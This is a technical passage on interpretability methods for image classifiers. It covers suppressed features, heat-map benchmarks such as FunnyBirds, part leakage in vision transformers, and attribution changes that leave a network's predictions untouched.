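Some neurons in the fruit fly's visual system work roughly this way: rightward motion activates them and leftward motion inhibits them. This helps the fly tell sideways motion from an approaching predator, whose growing image moves in several directions at once. Hesse and colleagues built a tiny convolutional network on the same principle and set its weights by hand. Its first layer measures left-to-right motion $L$ and right-to-left motion $R$ between two video frames. The "left to right" output is $L - R$, and the "both directions" output is $0.5L + 0.5R$. If $L$ is 2 and $R$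 is 0, the outputs are 2 and 1, so the network predicts "left to right". If both are 2, the outputs are 0 and 2, so it predicts "both directions".

They then tried to explain the first output with two standard methods. They applied integrated gradients to the left-to-right sequence, and they searched for the video patch that activates the output most. Both methods showed the left-to-right motion, but neither showed that right-to-left motion lowers the output. Because the weights are known, it is clear that the methods missed half of the mechanism.

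### Explaining "setter" on a photograph of a spaniel

In the toy car example, the soft-top unit contributes 0 to the margin on the sports car photograph because it is inactive there. On a photograph where its activation is 3, it contributes −6. Heat maps also give no credit to absent features, since no pixel in an ordinary setter photograph shows a spaniel's snout. With a baseline that contains the missing feature, like the "average car", an explanation can credit the absence, but only if it uses units or concepts instead of pixels.

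Hesse and colleagues' first remedy is to compute the target class's attribution on photographs of other classes. On a spaniel photograph, the setter attribution measures how much each region raises or lowers the setter logit. If the network uses the absence of a spaniel's snout as evidence for "setter", the snout should get a negative score.

The second remedy is to find the input that minimises a unit:

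$$\hat x = \arg\min_x z_j(x)$$

Here $z_j$ is the unit's value before the ReLU, which would set every negative value to zero. The search can use real image patches or adjust an artificial image step by step. In the motion detector, both remedies revealed the right-to-left motion.

Neuroscientists have used the same kind of search on models of real neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports many neurons in macaques that one visual feature excites and another suppresses. These neurons fire even when the animal looks at a plain grey screen, so the second feature has activity to reduce.

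Explaining the margin is still best for two similar classes. When the soft-top activation is 3, it lowers the sports car logit by 1.5 and raises the convertible logit by 4.5, so the margin changes by −6. Three quarters of that change is therefore ordinary evidence for "convertible". This split is partly arbitrary, as with the beagle and foxhound logits, but the effect on the margin is not.

### "Has a setter's snout" or "lacks a spaniel's snout"

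Two networks can make the same choices on ordinary photographs for different reasons. Suppose both have a unit for setter snouts and a unit for spaniel snouts, each with an activation of 0 or 1. The first network's margin for "setter" over "spaniel" is 2(setter snout) − 1, so it answers "setter" only if it detects a setter's snout. The second network's margin is 1 − 2(spaniel snout), so it answers "setter" unless it detects a spaniel's snout.

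| Photograph | Setter snout | Spaniel snout | First network's margin | Second network's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary setter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary spaniel | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dog with its snout hidden | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both dogs together | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't distinguish these networks, but attributions on both classes can. With a zero baseline, the setter-snout unit in the first network gets an attribution of 2 on the setter photograph, and the spaniel-snout unit in the second gets −2 on the spaniel photograph. All other attributions to these two units are zero.

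If there is only one feature, the distinction disappears, because "class 1 if there is a green pixel" and "class 2 if there is no green pixel" are the same rule.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar case in which different rules give the same answers on familiar images. A network learns to tell stars from moons using training images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It learns to use location instead of shape, so it does well on similar images but fails when the objects appear in different positions.

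Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, seem to have produced a real "lacks B" rule. They pasted a ball into every cat photograph but no dog photographs, and trained networks to tell the two animals apart. One network, an EfficientNet, classified 99% of such photographs correctly, but only 74% when the cat photographs contained no ball.

On photographs of dogs, the heat maps still mostly covered the dog. Schaaf and colleagues then replaced the most highlighted regions with random pixels, one small square at a time, and averaged the fall in the output over 100 steps. With maps from integrated gradients, the average fall was 0.72 for cats and 0.00 for dogs. Replacing random regions gave 0.04. The network apparently outputs "dog" unless it detects evidence of a cat, usually the ball, so a heat map that covers the dog is misleading about the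 reason for the output.

An EfficientNet trained without the balls showed the opposite imbalance, a fall of 0.18 for dogs and 0.04 for cats. A network can therefore rely mainly on one class's features even without a planted shortcut. Pasting a ball into the dog photographs would have tested the "lacks a ball" rule more directly, but Schaaf and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Pasting in patches that suppress a unit

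Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in ImageNet classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 photographs that activate it most. They then pasted a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the unit's activation again. The patches were either random, among those that activate the unit most, or among the eight that activate it least. The table shows the average activation over all units. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and its figures use the lowest value at any position in the image.

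| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The random patches show that covering a corner and adding an unnatural edge explain only a small part of the fall. Hesse and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Mu and Andreas, which describes units with logical formulas that can include "not". Patches showing the concept after "not" lowered VGG19's activations to 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units. The method finds concepts that don't overlap a unit's active areas, but these concepts don't necessarily suppress the unit.

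The least activating patches had a statistically distinguishable effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences, which is true by their definition, but that definition is easy to meet. They chose the patches with the lowest values from a large collection, so these patches should be expected to lower the average more than random ones do.

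Part of the fall may also not affect the network's answer. With larger patches the VGG19 average drops to −0.38, and a ReLU never outputs negative values, so the measurements must come from before the ReLU. Suppose a unit has values of 4, 4, 4 and 0 at four positions, and a patch changes the last to −8. The average falls from 3 to 1, but after the ReLU it is 3 both times. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) raises this concern about minimisation in general, since a ReLU discards the negative values that minimisation searches for.

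A second experiment matters more because it measures the network's answers. For every validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important unit in the last hidden layer, then pasted around the photograph's border the eight patches that activate that unit least. These patches changed the answer in 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches in the same places.

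These patches also show pieces of other objects, which can raise other classes' logits. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the test without letting any unit's activation rise above its original value, the answer changed in 8.2% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore has a small effect, and most of the 84% depends on what the patches add. Hesse and colleagues reasonably call this a conservative estimate, because they chose the patches to suppress only one unit.

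None of these tests measures how suppression affects the choice between two similar classes. One could measure this by removing the negative connections through which spaniel features suppress setter units, then counting how many photographs of spaniels the network labels "Irish setter".

### Do similar breeds suppress each other?

The evidence about similar classes comes mostly from inspecting images. Hesse and colleagues selected ResNet-50 units that supply at least 5% of a class's total attribution and compared the patches that activate each unit most and least. One unit that matters for "Border Collie" has low values on patches of Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. They report that units important for a class often seem to encode the absence of features from closely related classes. They argue that this is unlikely to be chance, given that there are 1,000 classes.

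They show three examples and don't count how many units follow the pattern. For each picture, they also chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand, and they acknowledge that the full sets can be more mixed. It would be more convincing to measure how often the suppressing class is a close relative, and compare that rate with the rate for randomly matched classes.

An experiment by Hamblin and colleagues suggests that the pattern may not be typical. They showed 48 people six images that strongly activate a feature in InceptionV1. Participants then tried to pick, from nine new images, the one that activates the feature most and the one that inhibits it most. They were good at finding the activating image in every layer tested. But they were significantly worse at finding the inhibiting image in the middle and late layers than in the first layer, where it often looks like the activating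 image with its colours reversed.

If close relatives usually suppressed each other, people might have noticed, since they saw the correct answers after each trial. However, the networks differ, and Hamblin and colleagues chose features at random rather than for their importance to a class. Their result is the better guide to a typical late feature, but the pattern could still hold for the features that separate similar breeds.

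### Suppression that carries no evidence

A unit can meet the definition of an encoded absence without using the absence as evidence. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels in other colours, and their number was unrelated to the class. As expected, a green pixel lowered the "no green" output. But the other pixels also lowered the "green" output, so by the definition that output encodes their absence. The network has no constant terms, so it probably uses these pixels in place of one to set a threshold that the green pixel must exceed.

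Superposition can also produce suppression, because the directions of unrelated patterns overlap. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six unrelated inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer hidden units, an input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Similarly, a spaniel's ear might produce negative signals to a setter unit only to cancel an accidental overlap between two patterns.

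Hamblin and colleagues therefore recommend studying images that strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. In these images, the unit would activate if its negative connections did not prevent it. For a setter unit, a useful image might show a dog with a setter's coat and a spaniel's snout. But superposition can also produce this combination of excitation and inhibition. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images often had large positive and negative attributions for many different units.

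### A missing patch as evidence of cancer

Encoded absences also matter when researchers try to stop a network from using a shortcut. In the ISIC collection of skin lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this problem by adding an artificial patch to every benign training photograph and to none of the malignant ones.

The usual remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the correct class's attribution falls on the patch. Only benign photographs contain patches, so this penalty covers only the benign output. The network can still treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalised the malignant output's attribution on the same photographs. If $\bar A$ is the average size of an output's attribution inside the patch, the new training objective is

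$$\mathcal{L} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\,(\bar A_{\text{benign}} + \bar A_{\text{malignant}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs. In the reversed photographs, only the malignant lesions have patches.

| Penalty | Photographs without patches | Reversed photographs | Malignant lesions with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
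| None | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Benign output only | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Both outputs | 81% | 59% | 43% |

The rise from 17% to 43% is good evidence that the usual penalty left the network relying on missing patches. When only half of the training photographs followed the pattern, the second penalty raised accuracy on the reversed photographs from 46% to 64%. With a vision transformer, it rose only from 56% to 60%.

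The corrected network recognises 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one, so Hesse and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their method "successfully removes the bias". They base this claim on photographs without patches, where the corrected network scores 81%, matching a network trained without any patches. Some of the gap between 88% and 43% may arise because the patch is distracting, but they don't report testing the network trained without patches on photographs that have them.

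The usual penalty fails because it constrains one logit, while the network's choice depends on the margin, the difference between the two classes' logits. Penalising the attribution of the margin might work as well as penalising both logits. It would need only one attribution per photograph, whereas the two penalties roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative attribution doesn't by itself prove that the network encodes an absence. In their own check, adding a patch to malignant photographs lowered the average malignant output from −0.06 to −0.73, which is direct evidence that the patch suppresses that output. The average negative attribution rose from 927 to 1,469. But the average was already 927 without the patch, so nearly two thirds of the final amount could have come from other features or from noise.

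## Birds with known parts: whether the highlighted part is the part used

In the skin lesion experiment, the researchers knew which shortcut the network was using because they had planted it. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance whether a network recognises a blue grosbeak by its wing, so nobody can tell whether a heat map that highlights the wing is right. Some studies compare heat maps with parts that people have labelled. For example, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) measures how closely a map matches labelled points such as the beak and tail. This shows which parts the map highlights, but the network may rely on something else.

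In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built artificial birds with removable parts so that they could check explanations against known correct answers. They found that many explanation methods can identify which parts belong to which species, but rank the parts poorly by how much the network depends on them. Later work on real birds found a more basic problem. In many recent networks, the activations at the wing also contain information about the head.

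### Fifty artificial species

Every FunnyBird has the same plain body and five parts: a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. They drew 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random to serve as species. A program renders the birds in 3D with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

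The program can also render the same scene without a chosen part. For half of the training images, it removed a random number of parts, from none to all five. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, so the training label divides the probability equally among them. Because of this training, a bird without a beak resembles the network's training images, unlike a blurred aircraft or a photograph with a grey square. This answers the usual objection to ablation, that the output may change merely because the image looks unnatural.

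Most pairs of these species are less alike than a beagle and an English foxhound. Two random combinations of parts differ in about four of the five parts on average, and only about ten of the 1,225 possible pairs of species should differ in just one.

### Scoring a heat map against removal

To measure how much a network depends on each part, Hesse and colleagues remove the parts one at a time and record how far the species' logit falls. They then add up the heat map's values over each part and check whether the map ranks the five parts in the same order. Their correctness score, also called single deletion, is

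$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two orders for image $n$. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0.5 and a reversed one 0.

Suppose removing each part shows that the tail matters most, followed by the wings, beak, feet and eyes. A map that swaps only the tail and wings scores 0.95. A map that ranks the parts beak, tail, feet, wings, eyes scores 0.75, although it puts the third most important part first and the second most important part fourth.

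A second score, called contrastivity or target sensitivity, tests whether an explanation changes with the class. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share exactly two parts with it. One might share its beak and wings, the other its feet and tail. The map for the first species should give more importance to the beak and wings, and less to the feet and tail, than the map for the second. The score is the share of these comparisons that come out as expected, so guessing gives about 0.5. The test uses only images on which the network itself responds to the parts in this way.

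This is an easy version of telling similar classes apart, because the evidence for each species is in a different place. With the grosbeak and the Grandala, the blue body is evidence for both. The few FunnyBirds species that differ in only one part would allow a harder test, in which a map of the margin should highlight only that part.

The third score, completeness, concerns the set of parts that an explanation marks as important. Keeping only those parts should preserve the network's answer, and removing them should change it. The set should also leave out any part whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.

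### Right for the class, wrong in the ranking

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network. The table gives correctness and contrastivity for four methods on three networks. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers random areas of the image and records the output.

| Method | VGG16: correctness | VGG16: contrastivity | ResNet-50: correctness | ResNet-50: contrastivity | ViT-B/16: correctness | ViT-B/16: contrastivity |
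|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

On ResNet-50, integrated gradients passes 98% of the comparisons between classes, but its ranking of the parts is only slightly better than random. The highest correctness in the study is 0.79. The methods rank differently on different networks, so a good result on one network is weak evidence about another.

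BagNet had the best average over the three scores, with a correctness of 0.76 and a contrastivity of 0.99. It classifies an image by examining small patches separately and adding up their evidence, so its heat map comes close to showing how it computes the answer.

Negative values mattered for telling classes apart. When Hesse and colleagues ignored the signs of the values in integrated gradients, the method's contrastivity fell from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. They suggest that negative values help identify parts that don't belong to a class.

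The paper suggests that the correctness scores may be low because the methods rank parts badly or because one number per part is too simple a description of the network. It also acknowledges that removing parts one at a time treats each part as if the network processed it separately.

The training labels make this problem worse. Four parts are nearly always enough to identify one of only 50 species, so the correct label usually stays the same when one part is missing. Training therefore teaches the network to give the same answer after most single-part removals. Removing a part can still lower the logit, but ranking the five parts by the size of the drop may reveal little about which ones the network needs. For example, if the network needs two parts but any two will do, there is no correct ranking of the five for a map to match.

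The answer key also covers only one species' logit. Recording how much each removal changes the difference between two chosen logits could provide an answer key for the margin from the same images, but the published scores don't include this.

Hesse and colleagues ran one direct test of an explanation for a pair of classes. The method, counterfactual visual explanations, works much like the feature swapping used on the cactus wren, but takes the replacements from a single image of the other species. With VGG16, the method made an average of 1.65 swaps between places that had no part in common when the two birds had the same pose and differed in one part. In one example, it exchanged a patch near an eye for a piece of neck. When the birds differed in about four parts, the average was 2.75. Such swaps may change the network's answer without showing a person how the two species differ.

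### A corrected score and three years of new methods

In 2023, ProtoPNet, a network that compares patches of an image with learned examples of parts, had the lowest correctness score among the heat maps and prototype explanations, at 0.24. That score means an average rank correlation of −0.52, so the explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse order. An error in the benchmark's code caused the low score. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) fixed the error, which raised correctness to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56.

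They also objected that the benchmark, when turning ProtoPNet's explanations into heat maps, filled a whole rectangle around each matched patch, sometimes covering almost the entire bird. Using the network's more detailed similarity maps instead raised correctness to 0.83 and contrastivity to 0.64. ProtoPNet's ranking of parts therefore went from the worst in the original study to better than any in it, although the network still distinguishes classes poorly. *SIC* (2025), which reports a correctness of 0.72 for its own self-explaining network, still lists ProtoPNet at the old figure of 0.24.

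Methods that explain an already trained network have improved little on this measure. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) modifies integrated gradients to reduce noise. At each step along the path, the method divides the change in the output among the pixels using a softmax of the squared derivatives. Its contrastivity is between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three networks, but its correctness is 0.61 on ResNet-50, 0.70 on VGG16 and 0.77 on the transformer. None of the six methods compared in the paper exceeds 0.78 in correctness on any network, which is below RISE's 0.79 from 2023.

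*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correctness of 0.64 and a contrastivity of 0.92 on ResNet-50 for a method that builds its heat maps from named concepts. This method did best of the six tested, but it was the only one given the benchmark's own five parts, which it used as its concepts. *ConEx* also reports a contrastivity of 0.68 for Grad-CAM, whereas Hesse and colleagues had reported 0.78 for ResNet-50, so implementation details can matter more than the difference between two methods. Even with the method unchanged, Hesse and colleagues found that the correctness of integrated gradients on ResNet-50 changed by 0.03 when they used a larger test set.

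Other researchers have made controlled changes to more realistic birds. *SUB* (2025) contains 38,400 generated images of 33 real species, each with one attribute replaced, and Klotz and colleagues made their edited bird pairs in a similar way. These images can show whether a network responds to an attribute, but they don't reproduce the FunnyBirds removal test, because the networks were not trained on birds with missing parts.

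### When the wing's activations describe the head

Many heat maps, including those of Grad-CAM and Finer-CAM, are computed from activations late in the network, on the assumption that an activation at the wing's position is about the wing. This assumption can fail in a vision transformer, where attention mixes information from different positions.

Suppose the last activation at the wing's position is 0.2(wing) + 0.8(head), where each feature is 1 if that part looks like a grosbeak's and 0 otherwise. The margin for "blue grosbeak" over "Grandala" is 5 times this activation. On a photograph of a grosbeak the margin is 5, and a heat map computed from the last layer places all of it on the wing. But changing the wing so that it no longer looks like a grosbeak's would lower the margin by only 1, while changing the head in the same way would lower it by 4. The map correctly shows the position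 of the activation that the final layer uses, but it doesn't show that this activation depends mostly on the head.

Tracing the margin back to the pixels gives the right answer in this example, and the FunnyBirds results are consistent with this. On the transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.48 for contrastivity, no better than guessing, while integrated gradients, which traces back to the pixels, scored 0.91. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that mixing between positions caused the gap.

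Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing directly in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They call it intra-object leakage and compare it to metonymy, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Their main test uses the part attributes labelled in CUB, such as a blue wing or a hooked bill.

### Masking late and masking early

Aniraj and colleagues automatically divided each bird into parts. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all the parts from the activations of one part. If wing activations contain information about only the wing, they should predict the wing's colour much better than head activations do.

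Part specificity measures this difference. For a part $g$, let $\mathcal{K}_g^+$ be the regions that match it and $\mathcal{K}_g^-$ the other regions. Then

$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^+|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^-|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

Here $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$ is the mean average precision with which region $k$ predicts the attributes of part $g$. It is high when the classifier ranks photographs that have an attribute above those that don't. The final score is the average of $\mathrm{PS}_g$ over all parts. A score of zero means the wrong regions predict a part's attributes as accurately as the right ones do.

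A low score may arise because the network mixed information from different parts or because the parts resemble each other. For example, a bird with a blue head often has blue wings, so the head is a good clue to the wing's colour. To separate these causes, Aniraj and colleagues extracted the activations in two ways. In late masking, the network processes the whole photograph, and they select the wing's activations at the end. In early masking, they block attention between the parts in every layer, so the wing's activations can use only the wing. If those activations still predict the head's attributes, they must do so from what the wing itself shows.

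The table gives part specificity for several vision transformers. The second dataset, CelebA, consists of portraits with labels such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling". CLIPpy is a version of CLIP designed to keep its features more local.

| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
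| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |

With late masking, DINOv3's activations from the right part predict attributes only slightly better than those from the wrong parts. The difference is 1.9 points for birds and 3.6 points for faces, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Early masking raises the score for every network. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase as about threefold on birds and tenfold on faces, but across the seven networks with both measurements, the average score rises about twofold on birds and sevenfold on faces. The evidence of leakage is clearer on faces. On birds, scores are low even with early masking, so much of the overlap probably reflects real similarities between the parts. For MAE, early masking adds only 0.007 to the score.

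These results show that the wing's activations contain information about the head, but not whether a species classifier uses that information. Still, they remove the usual reason for trusting the position of a bright patch. When a heat map computed from such activations highlights the wing, that doesn't show that the network used the wing.

### Giving each part its own path

Aniraj and colleagues' remedy is a two-stage network. The first stage finds the parts, and the second processes each part separately, so no information can pass between parts. This design raised part specificity from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces.

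Using only the isolated parts lowers mean average precision more when the attributes need more context. It fell from 34.7 to 34.2 on birds, but from 72.0 to 63.5 on faces. The network also slowed from 310 to 143 images per second.

Combining the predictions of both stages more than recovered the losses, with scores of 36.3 on birds and 73.9 on faces, but it brings back the first stage, whose activations mix the parts. On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues present the approach as both guaranteeing that a diagnosis uses the right region and raising accuracy, from 87.6 to 88.4 on their measure. But the 88.4 comes from the combination. Isolation holds only when the isolated stage is used alone, which lowers the score to 81.0.

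Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested whether species classifiers depend on leakage. They took transformers that explain their answers through parts or patches and made each explained region pass through the network alone. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction. These are the accuracies on CUB, in per cent:

| Classifier | Original | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
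|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

The second column exaggerates the dependence, because these networks had not been trained on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points at first, but after retraining it was less than 4 points below its original accuracy, so its regions contain nearly enough information by themselves. ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT were still at least 28 points below their original accuracy after retraining, which is much stronger evidence that their explained regions don't contain what the classifier needs. SOP already processes groups of features separately, and retraining improved its accuracy.

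Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced one region at a time with the photograph's average colour. ProtoPNet's evidence for the region remained at 84% of its original value, and ProtoViT's at 83%. They conclude that the retained evidence must come from the rest of the image. But when they removed everything except the region, ProtoViT's evidence for it changed by only 10%. Both results could occur because the region and its surroundings are each enough to produce the evidence, or because the score stays high whatever the image shows. Either way, a high score for a part does not reliably show that the network needed it.

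Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides each bird into six parts and processes each one alone. It also processes each of the 15 pairs of parts, in case two parts together provide evidence that neither provides separately. Each logit is the sum of the parts' terms and the pairs' terms, so the margin between any two species divides exactly:

$$z_P - z_Q = \sum_{k}\big(z_P^{(k)} - z_Q^{(k)}\big) + \sum_{u<v}\big(z_P^{(uv)} - z_Q^{(uv)}\big)$$

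The first sum covers single parts $k$, and the second covers pairs $u$ and $v$. By default, the explanations compare the predicted species with the average of the next three, but comparing it with a single named species would directly answer "why P rather than Q?"

Isolating the parts from one another lowers accuracy only slightly. The larger version of the network scores 91.9% on CUB, compared with 92.6% when all the parts can exchange information. Across the datasets in the paper's main comparison, the drop is between 0.7 and 3.2 points.

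To check the explanations, Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from 200 photographs and compared the effects with the contributions given in each classifier's explanations. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. Much of IsoPartFormer's high correlation follows from its design, since removing a part can affect only that part's term and the terms for its pairs. In a control that tested isolation itself, adding it to a simpler version with the same parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

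They also replaced a part with the same part from a bird of another species. On the fine-grained datasets, the new part's term favoured the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%, while the other parts' terms hardly changed. Swapping parts is a more natural intervention than covering them with a patch of average colour, and it tests the same link between a part and its reported contribution.

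The parts' terms are not quite isolated from one another. A network outlines the parts from an image of the whole bird, and each part's term is weighted by that part's share of the bird's area. Removing the head could therefore still change the wing's term by changing an outline or the total area. The measured leakage of zero presumably holds only when the outlines are fixed.

IsoPartFormer's explanations also apply only to its own classifications. They can't show whether the network behind the grosbeak heat map used the wing, because isolating the parts produces a different classifier, which may recognise the same bird from different evidence.

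## Same predictions, different attributions: networks altered without changing their output

Altering a network can change its heat maps or unit scores a great deal while leaving its probabilities exactly the same for every image. This is a problem for methods meant to explain the network's choices, because those choices haven't changed. Explaining the margin instead of a single logit completely solves one version of this problem, but not the others.

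### Adding the same amount to every logit

The number we add to every logit can differ from one image to the next, and the probabilities still won't change. Let $g(x)$ be any function of the image, and add it to every logit. The new probability of class $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{z_k + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The derivative of a single logit does change, by the derivative of $g$, which can take any value because $g$ can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

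In the toy car example, suppose we subtract twice the wheel activation from every logit, including the sofa's.

| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Sports car logit | 11 | 3 |
| Convertible logit | 6 | −2 |
| Sofa logit | 4 | −4 |
| Probability of "sports car" | 99% | 99% |
| Wheel's contribution to sports car logit | 8 | 0 |
| Wheel's contribution to margin over convertible | 0 | 0 |
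| Hard top's contribution to margin over convertible | 5 | 5 |

The wheel rules out the sofa in both networks, by raising the sports car logit by 8 in the original and lowering the sofa logit by 8 in the altered one. Judging by the sports car logit alone, the wheel would seem to be the main reason for the answer in the original network and irrelevant in the altered one.

### A soccer ball and an empty corner

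Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to a real network, a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. They added the following amount to every logit:

$$t = 10\sum_k A_{00k}$$

Here $A_{00k}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at the top left position of the last pooling layer. On a photograph containing a soccer ball, the original network's Grad-CAM map highlights the ball. The altered network's map highlights the upper left corner, although the two networks output identical probabilities. The altered network's map also highlights this corner for the class "maze" on the same photograph, and on a photograph of a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities are the same for both networks.

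The jump to the corner is slightly puzzling. Standard Grad-CAM averages each feature map's derivative over all positions, so adding $t$ raises every feature map's weight by the same amount. This should brighten every position with high total activation, not the corner in particular. Lerma and Lucas don't discuss this, and may have used a variant that keeps each position's own derivative. Their argument holds either way, because both kinds of map would change while the predictions stayed the same.

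Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because training adjusts weights according to their effect on the loss, and $t$ doesn't change the probabilities from which the loss is calculated. Lerma and Lucas distinguish the altered network from one that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A heat map that highlights the watermark is correct because that network uses the watermark, whereas the altered VGG-19 uses the corner no more than the original did.

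The training loss doesn't constrain the shared term, so it is surprising that ordinary networks have sensible-looking gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what photographs of each class look like. They trained some versions of a ResNet to strengthen this property and another to weaken it. They used each version's gradients to pick the least relevant pixels for the ordinary ResNet, replaced those pixels and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Accuracy stayed higher when they picked the pixels with the strengthened versions' gradients than when they used the ordinary network's own. This suggests that a logit's gradient reflects more than how its own network chooses between classes.

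### Why the margin is immune

The shared term disappears when we subtract one logit from another:

$$(z_P + g) - (z_Q + g) = z_P - z_Q$$

The margin is therefore the same function as before, so its derivatives with respect to the pixels and the unaltered hidden units are also the same.

A stronger result follows from the softmax formula. The ratio of two probabilities is $e^{z_P - z_Q}$, so

$$z_P - z_Q = \log p_P - \log p_Q$$

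Two networks that give the same probabilities for every image also have the same margins, however different they are inside. If we attribute the margin to pixels using integrated gradients with the same baseline, we get the same heat map for both. This is a good reason to explain margins even when the classes are not especially similar.

The shared term cancels only when the rival class's logit is subtracted in full. Finer-CAM's default setting explains $z_P - 0.6\,z_Q$, which still contains 40% of the shared term. Setting the coefficient γ to 1 removes it entirely. The weighted contrast also removes it, because the weights on the rival classes add up to one.

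The proof also requires the predictions to be identical. Suppose we add $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,a)$ to the margin, where $a$ is one unit's activation. The margin moves by at most 0.001, which rarely changes an answer, but the unit's influence can change by up to 10. Srinivas and Fleuret use a similar wave to show that the gradient of the training loss is unreliable too. Integrated gradients change much less here. Because they are linear and complete, the unit's credit changes by no more than 0.002.

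### Doubling the hard-top unit

Hidden units raise a different problem, which the margin doesn't solve. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so we can double all the weights that feed the hard-top unit, along with its constant, and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing what the rest of the network receives. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this rescaling for any hidden neuron and any positive factor. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends its results on rescaling to networks with pooling and skip connections.

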